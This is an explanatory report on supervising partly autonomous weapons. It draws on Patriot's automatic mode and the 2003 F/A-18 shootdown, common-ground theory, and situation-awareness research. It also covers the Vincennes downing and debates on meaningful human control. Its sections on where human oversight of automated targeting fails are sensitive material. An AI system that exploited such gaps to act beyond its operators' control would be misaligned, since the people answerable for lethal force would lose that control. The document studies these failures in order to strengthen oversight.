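# Human-machine teaming for weapons operators: common ground, training and fitness to supervise

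## What a weapons operator does when the system can act by itself

Many weapons can now detect and classify targets by themselves, and some can also fire on them. Armed forces still put these weapons in the charge of an *operator*, a person at the controls or in the crew who can authorise, supervise or stop an engagement. *Human-machine teaming* means arranging the work so that people and a partly autonomous system depend on each other and adjust to each other to reach a shared goal. Much of the operator's job is to watch the system, and the operator must step in when it is wrong. The usual proposals for making operators fit for this job are training, competence tests and careful selection.

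### One track through a Patriot battery

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, which entered service in January 1984, was one of the first American weapons that could use lethal force with little human oversight. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is a long first-hand account of it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with the system for more than 35 years and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

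A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station, where the operators sit. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force controlling authority above it grants permission to engage. The operator is therefore one of several people involved in an engagement, and the one with the most direct control over firing.

When the radar detects an object, the system opens a *track*, a running record of where the object is and how it moves, and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or a missile built to home in on radars. Identification, which means establishing whose object it is, may require more evidence than the radar provides. The crew adds what it knows from other sources, such as that friendly aircraft are due back along that route, and considers whether the object is hostile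 and whether the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a crew may fire) make it a valid target.

The next step is the decision to engage, which Patriot's two operating modes handle differently. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

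In practice, semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, and neither outcome is safe in all conditions. If an operator in semi-automatic mode is distracted or unsure and doesn't act, no missile launches, and a real attack may get through to whatever the battery protects. In automatic mode, the same inaction lets a missile launch at an object that the software has judged, rightly or wrongly, to be a threat.

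One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered air, where its software has far more chances to mistake one object for another. Hawley and his colleagues concluded during development that the automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

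Army crews switched to automatic mode when they engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because an engagement against a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. An army that wants to stop such missiles has to accept some version of that mode, whatever it thinks of the risks.

### Forms of control, teaming and the contested standard

Hawley describes a continuum from manual work to full autonomy. Under *manual control*, people perform most or all of the task. Under *in-the-loop control*, the machine may do much of the finding and sorting, but the system fires only if a person authorises the engagement, as with Patriot in semi-automatic mode. Under *supervisory control*, also called on-the-loop control, the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, as with Patriot in automatic mode. Hawley calls a system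 autonomous when people cannot intervene.

Official terms follow similar lines but don't match exactly. US policy calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets an operator has selected, and "operator-supervised" if it selects and engages targets itself while an operator can halt it. Writers constantly confuse these terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The mistake obscures whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to engage or will engage unless the operator stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that states have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

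The forms of control divide up authority, whereas teaming concerns what each side supplies to the other. A Patriot crew has knowledge that the radar cannot provide, and it needs the machine to explain clearly how it has classified a track and what it will do next. Good teaming would let the crew and the machine exchange this information in time to change the outcome. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. On the definition above, that is supervisory control with rather little teaming, because the crew can stop the machine but can hardly adjust to it or get it to adjust to them.

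*Meaningful human control* is a standard for judging such arrangements, under which a person must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to be answerable for it. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. Ioana Puscas, in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces its influence to its focus on critical decisions about lethal force. A person is "in the loop" if they have any place in the sequence, even if they only press a button whenever a light comes on, but few people would call that real control. Puscas also notes that nobody has resolved the phrase's ambiguities, including which legal duties would follow from it. How much understanding and time a person needs also remains unsettled.

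People can also control a weapon without firing it themselves. Puscas reports three practical measures that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2020. Designers and commanders can restrict the weapon itself, for example the types of target it may attack, or restrict where it operates, and people can supervise it during use. Only supervision depends on the operator at the moment of engagement, so the operator may have little to do on a narrow mission in empty airspace but has a great deal to do when the same weapon is used over a busy air corridor.

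### Missile crews, drone controllers and target reviewers

The Patriot crew is an example of one kind of operator, the crew of a defensive missile system. Targets come to the crew at a time the attacker chooses, and the crew may have very little time to judge them. The weapon's use is also comparatively confined, since it protects a known area against a limited set of flying objects.

The controller of a single remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The controller's knowledge of the scene, though, comes through an *interface*, the screens, alarms and controls that link person and machine. Puscas writes that for an interface to be a means of control, it must let the operator monitor the system's behaviour, and deactivate or override the system when it fails.

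Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person can choose the target of such a drone and have no part in its final flight. One person cannot fly several drones by hand at once, so a controller in charge of several moves further towards supervisory control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, discussed this case before a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026. She questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before harm occurs, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

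Other operators only review targets that software has proposed. Decision support systems combine intelligence from many sources to nominate and rank targets, which people then approve or reject. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets at a pace without recent precedent during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

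The reviewer formally has more control than anyone described so far, because nothing happens without approval. But Mysyshyn said at the hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. A reviewer may see only a finished conclusion, several steps removed from the intelligence behind it, whereas a Patriot operator sees the same air picture that the system uses.

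Sources disagree on whether targeting software counts as a weapon. Puscas does not class a system as autonomous just because it uses machine learning to define a type of target, as long as an operator sees the result and decides whether to engage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon system. This second view is more useful for training, because it makes the people who review the software's output weapons operators, so rules on operators' preparation should cover them too. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked at the same September hearing for specialised training for staff who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

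### What official rules ask of operators

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version, and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

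This duty concerns design and does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon under supervisory control can satisfy it by leaving people an "appropriate" level of judgment, but the phrase does not define "appropriate".

The Department of Defense directive also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. The directive makes the military departments responsible for training operators and commanders in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface requirement depends on this training, because the interface only has to be understandable to trained operators.

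A revision may already have replaced this text. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary asking for safeguards against any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, but on 16 September Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the governing rule, and no public replacement has been confirmed. There is clear pressure to change the wording, since US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026).

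At the United Nations, states address these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has met formally to discuss them since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles by consensus, which call for human-machine interaction that ensures compliance with international law. The "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on the operational context and the weapon as a whole. The principles set no standard for the operator's preparation. The group's 2023 report listed appropriate training and instructions for human operators among the measures states should take where necessary, but did not define "appropriate".

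The Seventh Review Conference of the convention, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, could have turned such language into a mandate for a treaty. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, and the conference did not settle that question. States gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. According to Mother Jones, arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed such rules, and the convention can act only if all its members agree. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Humanitarian law applies to what operators do, but no treaty on autonomous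 weapons specifies how armed forces must train them.

Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" in the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, its defence ministry's rulebook on AI, according to a comparison of national standards in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The ministry's wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Oversight" sounds closer to supervision than to approval, and "judgment" could mean either. An officer writing a training course could not learn from any of these phrases what an operator must know, or which test and score would prove it.

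The rules nonetheless all assume that a trained and informed person at the controls keeps the weapon under human control, as does much of the case for letting weapons act by themselves under supervision. That is true only if the operator knows what the machine is doing, checks it as closely as its chance of error warrants, still has the skill to take over after months of watching, and has the time and authority to say no.

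## Common ground between operator and system

*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share, know they share, and keep up to date. Without it, an operator may know exactly what a weapon is doing but be wrong about what the rest of the crew thinks it is doing. Knowing that something is shared matters as much as sharing it. If a missile crew and its headquarters both know which mode the system is in, but neither knows that the other knows, each has to ask or guess whether the other knows before relying on it.

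### How people establish that they understand each other

The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes *grounding* as the process by which two people add to their common ground. One person says something (the presentation phase), and the other gives evidence of having understood it (the acceptance phase). Until then, the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, or may have caught the words but missed the meaning.

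In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On their account, he uttered his question at the start but did not succeed in asking it until she had cleared up the part she was unsure of.

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so unless someone objects. This evidence can be an acknowledgement such as a nod, a reply that fits what came before, or at least unbroken attention. How much they want depends on what is at stake. The *grounding criterion* is met when both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Gossip needs much less evidence than a telephone number, which callers to British directory enquiries repeated back more than 70% of the time.

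Military crews use read-backs for the same reason. But a read-back shows only that the listener heard the words correctly, and the sender and receiver can still understand the order differently.

When understanding fails, people repair it. Speakers usually correct themselves, because a correction by the listener takes extra turns. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that partners repair, expand or replace a description until both accept what it refers to. Partners try to keep their combined effort low, and the medium affects how much effort each technique for reaching understanding takes. People in the same room can see what the other is looking at, but on the telephone they can't, and with typed messages even a well-timed "okay" becomes difficult. Operators at separate consoles therefore have to put into words much of what they would see if they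 sat side by side.

### How teams keep common ground and lose it

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended the theory from conversation to teamwork. It defines an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on the others. The parties also enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to coordinate, repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out.

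A team starts with its members' training, procedures, and knowledge of each other's roles and habits. Members add to this by preparing together and agreeing on routines. Once work begins, they remind each other of their assumptions and update anyone who was looking elsewhere. They also watch for signs that someone understands the situation differently, and stop to resolve any difference they find.

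The receiver of any signal between operator and system must attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it, a sequence the psychologist Herbert Clark called a ladder. Someone who acts sensibly on a message has probably read it, but the sender cannot safely assume it has been read just because it was sent. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues describe, a critical event appeared on a large display shared by the brigade commander and his staff. The commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so it was not common ground even though the display was in front of both men, and he called the man on the radio to point it out.

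Klein and colleagues think some loss of common ground is inevitable. Team members may be new to each other, see different data, carry different workloads or receive orders without the reasons for them. One failure that they came across repeatedly, the "Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown", goes like this:

1. One person believes that another knows something.
2. The other does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
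3. He therefore doesn't ask.
4. The first person takes the absence of a question as proof that he knows.

From then on the first person interprets everything the second does in the light of this mistake, until something happens that makes no sense.

In a flight simulator, researchers presented an airline crew with a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. He reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he could keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

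The first officer heard the question clearly, so a read-back would not have helped. Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back is a general remedy, because people tend to spell out their understanding only when they are already unsure of it. In another of their cases, they thought explaining the purpose of the request would have been better.

### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

Common ground is easily confused with mental models, situation awareness and trust, which all support it. A *mental model* is a person's working picture of how something functions. Two operators who took the same course may have matching models of an automatic mode, but the match is common ground only if each knows what the other learned. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and one person can have it alone. *Trust* concerns how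 far someone relies on a person or machine. An operator can rely heavily on a system whose next action he can't predict, or refuse to rely on one he understands thoroughly.

*Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment shows an effect of common ground only if it holds the information constant and varies whether that information is shared. Few claims about human-machine teaming would pass this test. For example, if a crew does better after engineers add a common display, its members may have coordinated better, or they may simply have had more information.

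### What a machine team player would have to do

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turns the theory into a list of requirements for machines. The list covers software agents and robots generally, and the right-hand column below applies it to a weapons console.

| Requirement | At a weapons console |
|---|---|
| Enter a Basic Compact | The system warns the crew when it can no longer do its part, for example because interference is degrading the radar |
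| Model the other participants | It registers that the crew is still checking a track |
| Be predictable | Similar tracks in the same mode lead to the same action |
| Be directable | The crew can hold fire on one track without shutting down the whole defence |
| Reveal status and intentions | The crew can see the mode, the next action and the time left before it |
| Interpret signals | The system distinguishes an order to prepare from an order to fire |
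| Negotiate goals | The crew can change what the system protects first |
| Plan collaboratively | The crew can revise an engagement plan while it is running |
| Manage attention | An alert picks out the one doubtful track among many |
| Control the cost of coordination | Checking a classification takes seconds, with no search through menus |

Designers often work with a shorter list: observability, predictability and directability. This list is associated with coactive design, an approach Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues built around interdependence in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The designer first asks what each party needs from the other to do its part, then decides how much the machine should do alone.

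*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) defines *observability* as people's ability to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Autopilots have lacked this. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, so the pilots take over late and unprepared. A weapons console would have a similar fault if it showed the same firm label, "ballistic missile", whether the radar data behind it were strong or poor.

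*Predictability* means the operator can tell beforehand what the system will do. It depends on *mode awareness*, which is knowing which operating mode the system is in and what it will do next in that mode. An operator can read the mode correctly off a screen and still not know what the system will do next.

A simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues recount, shows how pilots can lose common ground with automation. Pilots programmed altitude limits for their approach to a runway, and air traffic control then moved them to a parallel runway. When they entered the change, the software deleted the altitude limits, which a human copilot would have assumed still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did notice at some point, only 2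 caught the problem in time to keep the aircraft from breaking the limits.

Designers also want machines to adapt to their operators, but *Ten Challenges* warns that a machine that adapts more may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be less willing to adapt to it.

*Directability* means that people can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need to. An abort switch gives them a little of this ability, at the last moment. Klein and colleagues favour "policies", limits that people set on the machine's behaviour from outside and can change while it runs. A crew could forbid the system to engage anything in a certain air corridor without approval. Such a limit is safe only if everyone knows how it interacts with the system's current mode. In 2003 a Patriot battalion imposed a similar limit without knowing how it would interact with the system's mode.

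### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado early in the Iraq war, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, according to Hawley. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before anything fired.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was directing the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted the batteries prepared in case they had to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker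 as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 destroyed the jet.

The people and machines involved were working from different assumptions and data:

- The commanders assumed that standby guaranteed a human decision before any launch.
- The tactical director assumed that "ready" meant prepared, and that the batteries would take it that way. Hawley says he either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot what that mode would do once a launcher was ready.
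- The battery crews had an order from above and a track that the system classed as a ballistic missile. They did what their training had taught them to do. They may have taken the order as permission to fire, or may have overlooked its effect as the director did.
- The Patriot software had a hostile track, an automatic mode setting and a launcher at ready. Those conditions were enough for a launch. The director's intention was not among its inputs, because his words went to people and only the change in launcher status reached the software.
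- The missile's seeker had a patch of sky to search, and no information that the original track was false.

Keeping the launchers on standby as a safeguard changed what "ready" meant. The word had described a state of preparation, but with the system in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready became the last human act before firing. The commanders had added a human decision to the sequence, but the director didn't know he was making that decision when he returned a launcher to ready.

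A failure of mode awareness is the simpler explanation for the order, since a director who remembered the automatic mode would presumably have given a different one. Common ground helps to explain why nobody caught the mistake. The crews could check the batteries' mode, but only the director knew what he intended, and neither side had a reason to mention what it assumed the other already knew.

The misunderstanding could have been repaired at several points. When commanders introduced the standby procedure, they could have set separate wordings for "prepare" and "fire", and made sure that both sides knew what a ready launcher would do in automatic mode. When the order came, a crew member could have replied that the battery was in automatic and would fire. Repeating the order word for word would not have helped, since both sides already agreed on the words. The console could have warned that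 the next change of launcher status would release a missile. Someone could also have questioned the track, although a ballistic missile engagement leaves little time for that.

The last chance came after launch, when the crew could still have aborted the missile. An Army board of inquiry found that there was enough evidence by then to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this finding hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged the F/A-18. His objection is persuasive. Aborting required much more of the director than the earlier repairs did, because he had to realise within seconds that his order to prepare had fired a missile and that the target was false.

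After the shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. The Army later increased oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching trainees to question the system's classification of a track.

### Can a machine hold common ground?

The Patriot software registered the launchers' status but had no access to the reason for the order. People disagree about whether better engineering could close that gap or whether a machine, by its nature, cannot share an understanding with a person.

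On the collaborator view, capable machines will serve as team members. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, drew on interviews with 17 serving officers. Neads and colleagues expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military operations as the soldiers beside them. They write that, functionally, such systems will "cease to be mere tools and become de facto team members", but that this depends on how soldiers use the systems and how far they trust them. This claim concerns the work a machine does and does not require the machine to understand anything.

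In *Do We Collaborate with What We Design?* (2023), Evans, Robbins and Bryson take the tool view, that people use the machines they design and do not collaborate with them. William Clancey, a computer scientist, made the related argument in 2004 that collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project beyond an assigned job or task. He preferred to call software agents "assistants". On the tool view, a Patriot system that fires at a false track has not let its teammates down, because only the people who built it, set its mode and gave the orders could have reached an understanding and broken it.

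Klein and colleagues replied that few researchers would deny the difference. They kept the language of teamwork because it encourages designers to build machines that cause fewer surprises. They conceded that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other, and that people would have to compensate for whatever the machine lacked. The best they could imagine was a teammate like a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating.

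That judgment is more than twenty years old, and language models have since brought the interpretation of ordinary speech much closer. But interpreting an order correctly does not commit a system to warning anyone when it is about to fail, and nobody can hold it to such a commitment.

Some researchers doubt that common ground is a sound idea even between people. *Reconsidering Common Ground* (2003), which examined Clark's theory in the operating room, recommended describing joint activity without the "troublesome notions" of grounding and common ground. In a later commentary, Koschmann objected that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step in an exchange. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (computer-supported cooperative work) defends the theory, arguing that most criticisms concern its account of spoken conversation and that its broader model of joint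 action remains useful. The F/A-18 case also suggests that the broader model is useful, because an investigator can establish who had which information and who could have asked, even though nobody can observe what the director and the crews mutually believed.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that developers and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" much as companies use green labels, to make a system look safe without showing what the person in it achieves. They accept that some systems contain a real loop, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. But they say that systems that only produce decisions have no such return path.

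By that test, the phrase "in the loop" suits a Patriot battery better than it suits software that proposes targets for approval. But a real loop gave no protection in 2003. People had to act before a missile could launch, and the person giving the order did not know what that action would do. The critique is about the loop, but the word "teammate" can mislead in the same way if it implies an understanding that nobody has tested.

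Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. It also tended to reduce performance where the AI outperformed people, and to improve it where the AI didn't. These findings undercut the assumption that adding a person to a capable machine must improve its decisions, although the studies were not of weapons crews.

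For weapons, treating the system as a tool gives a better account of responsibility, because only people can be answerable for a shot. The teamwork literature is more useful to engineers because its requirements can be checked at a console, whatever one thinks about machine minds. For example, an armed force can require a system to show its mode and warn of a launch without considering it a teammate.

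### People and systems that learn about each other

Recent research asks whether operator and machine can build up something like common ground over time. In *co-learning*, the person learns how the system behaves while the system adjusts to the person. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled this for a military planning team. Their model tracks human expertise, AI competence, shared situation awareness, trust, the person's workload and the authority delegated to the AI. Authority changes according to

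$$\dot{U} = k_1 T + k_2 S - k_3 \sigma$$

where $\dot{U}$ is the rate at which the AI gains authority, $T$ is trust, $S$ is shared situation awareness and $\sigma$ is uncertainty in the environment. The $k$ values set how much each one counts.

The test case was an invented cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city where hospitals use the same networks. For the first 30 minutes, expertise, trust and shared awareness rose, and the AI slowly gained authority. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's autonomy, and civilian harm came to outweigh military advantage.

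The starting values show how much such a result depends on the modeller's choices. Trust starts at 0.40 with a weight of 0.45, so it contributes 0.18. Shared awareness (0.25 × 0.35) and uncertainty (0.35 × 0.25) cancel exactly. At first, therefore, the AI gains authority from trust alone, before the team has built much shared understanding. An armed force might well want the opposite rule. The simulation involved no people, so it can show what follows from the assumptions but not how a crew would behave.

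Maathuis and Cools also report an experiment with a human-robot team in an urban search-and-rescue testbed. Structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. An operator who can correctly explain what a weapon will do next may therefore still fail to step in when needed, so a test of the operator's understanding does not show whether they will intervene.

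## Keeping the operator informed: situation awareness and transparency

An operator needs situation awareness to overrule a weapon in time. Most researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. At level 1, for example, an operator sees a track 15 miles away at 11,000 feet. At level 2, the operator understands that the aircraft is climbing along an airway as an airliner would. At level 3, the operator expects it to pass overhead in under three minutes and fly on.

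Researchers can't just ask operators how aware they are, because an operator who has missed a track doesn't know it. Endsley's method uses a simulator. The experimenter stops the exercise at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks where each track was, which ones were climbing, which could attack and what each would have done in the next minute. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record and scores each level of situation awareness separately.

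Freezing a simulation to question the operator is often criticised for testing memory. An operator who knows where to find an altitude may see no reason to memorise it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time the answers, but their questions may draw attention to something the operator would otherwise have ignored. Neither method shows whether the operator would act well, so a careful experiment also measures performance. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, and assessed awareness, workload and task performance separately.

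### Out of the loop

People who only watch an automated process tend to do badly when they suddenly have to take over. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into two difficulties: noticing that something has failed, and working out what state the system is in. The accidents they list include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been a failure of mode awareness.

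Endsley and Esin Kiris put the problem to an experimental test in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants chose routes in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The experiment had five levels of control:

1. The person decided alone.
2. The program made recommendations and the person decided.
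3. The program decided, but acted only if the person consented.
4. The program acted unless the person vetoed its decision.
5. The program acted without the person.

Levels 3 and 4 correspond closely to in-the-loop and supervisory control of a weapon. The program then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

People who had been working with full automation took longer to decide after the failure, and slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. The loss was at level 2, meaning that participants had kept up with the basic facts about as well as people who worked manually but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. The size of the loss depended largely on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people who have to choose work out what the information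 implies, which they don't need to do when they watch a program choose.

These participants lost time, but they were not under fire. A slow decision is often more dangerous for a missile crew than for a driver choosing a route.

In a follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that people did best when the machine carried out the actions, as long as it worked, but recovered worse from its failures if they had taken no part in those actions. Performance was worse when person and machine generated the options together than when either did so alone. More participation is therefore not automatically better, and a designer has to decide which parts of the task the operator should keep.

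### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar with computers and displays. It correctly recorded the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit, but several of the crew believed that the aircraft was descending towards them.

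The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from USS Vincennes's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. An identification supervisor picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the supervisor had pointed his equipment at the airfield and it did not follow the Airbus automatically. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens, which displayed the crew's guess as part of the tactical picture.

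The captain and his senior officers relied on those screens, which could not show altitude in real time. An operator had to select the track at a console to read its altitude, and he could tell whether the aircraft was climbing only by remembering the previous number and comparing the two. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what four crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Aegis data | A crew member's recollection |
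|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest he saw |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| During the engagement | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The altitudes that crew members recalled afterwards are too high for the early part of the flight and too low for the later part, so together they describe a dive that never happened. Crew members also reported a descent at the time. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture up to date, reported falling altitude at every break on the voice circuit and was apparently yelling by the end. The captain's adviser on air threats relayed these reports to the captain as fact, without checking the console directly in front of his own seat. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people,"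 the adviser told the investigators. The captain was using his own display to follow the gunboats. He turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

Some of the crew were also confused about the state of their own system. One operator pressed the button more than 20 times to request a fire-control radar, while the colleague who had to authorise it had not finished the sequence. That colleague kept pressing "engage" in response to a prompt to select a weapon.

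Medical experts who advised the US Department of Defense investigators suggested that the Vincennes crew thought the airliner was descending because of "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of a story rejects whatever does not fit it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, but Aegis then switched to 4131, the number used by the nearby frigate USS Sides, and 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

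The tapes partly support this second account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator did select the new 4474 for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, well above its real speed. But a mistaken number explains only one wrong answer, and the reports of a descent continued while consoles showed the airliner climbing. Both explanations could be true, since a wrong reading could have started the error and the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 could have kept it going.

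On Vincennes, people's interpretation seems to have altered what they perceived. This doesn't fit a simple reading of the three levels, in which perception comes first and understanding is built on it.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude settled the decision, since the aircraft was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". One officer aboard Vincennes had called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of Sides also judged it to be an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, but he assumed that Vincennes had better information and didn't share his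 judgment, so the two ships lacked common ground.

### What TADMUS changed and measured

Crowe recommended better "human engineering" of the Aegis displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The Navy also set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

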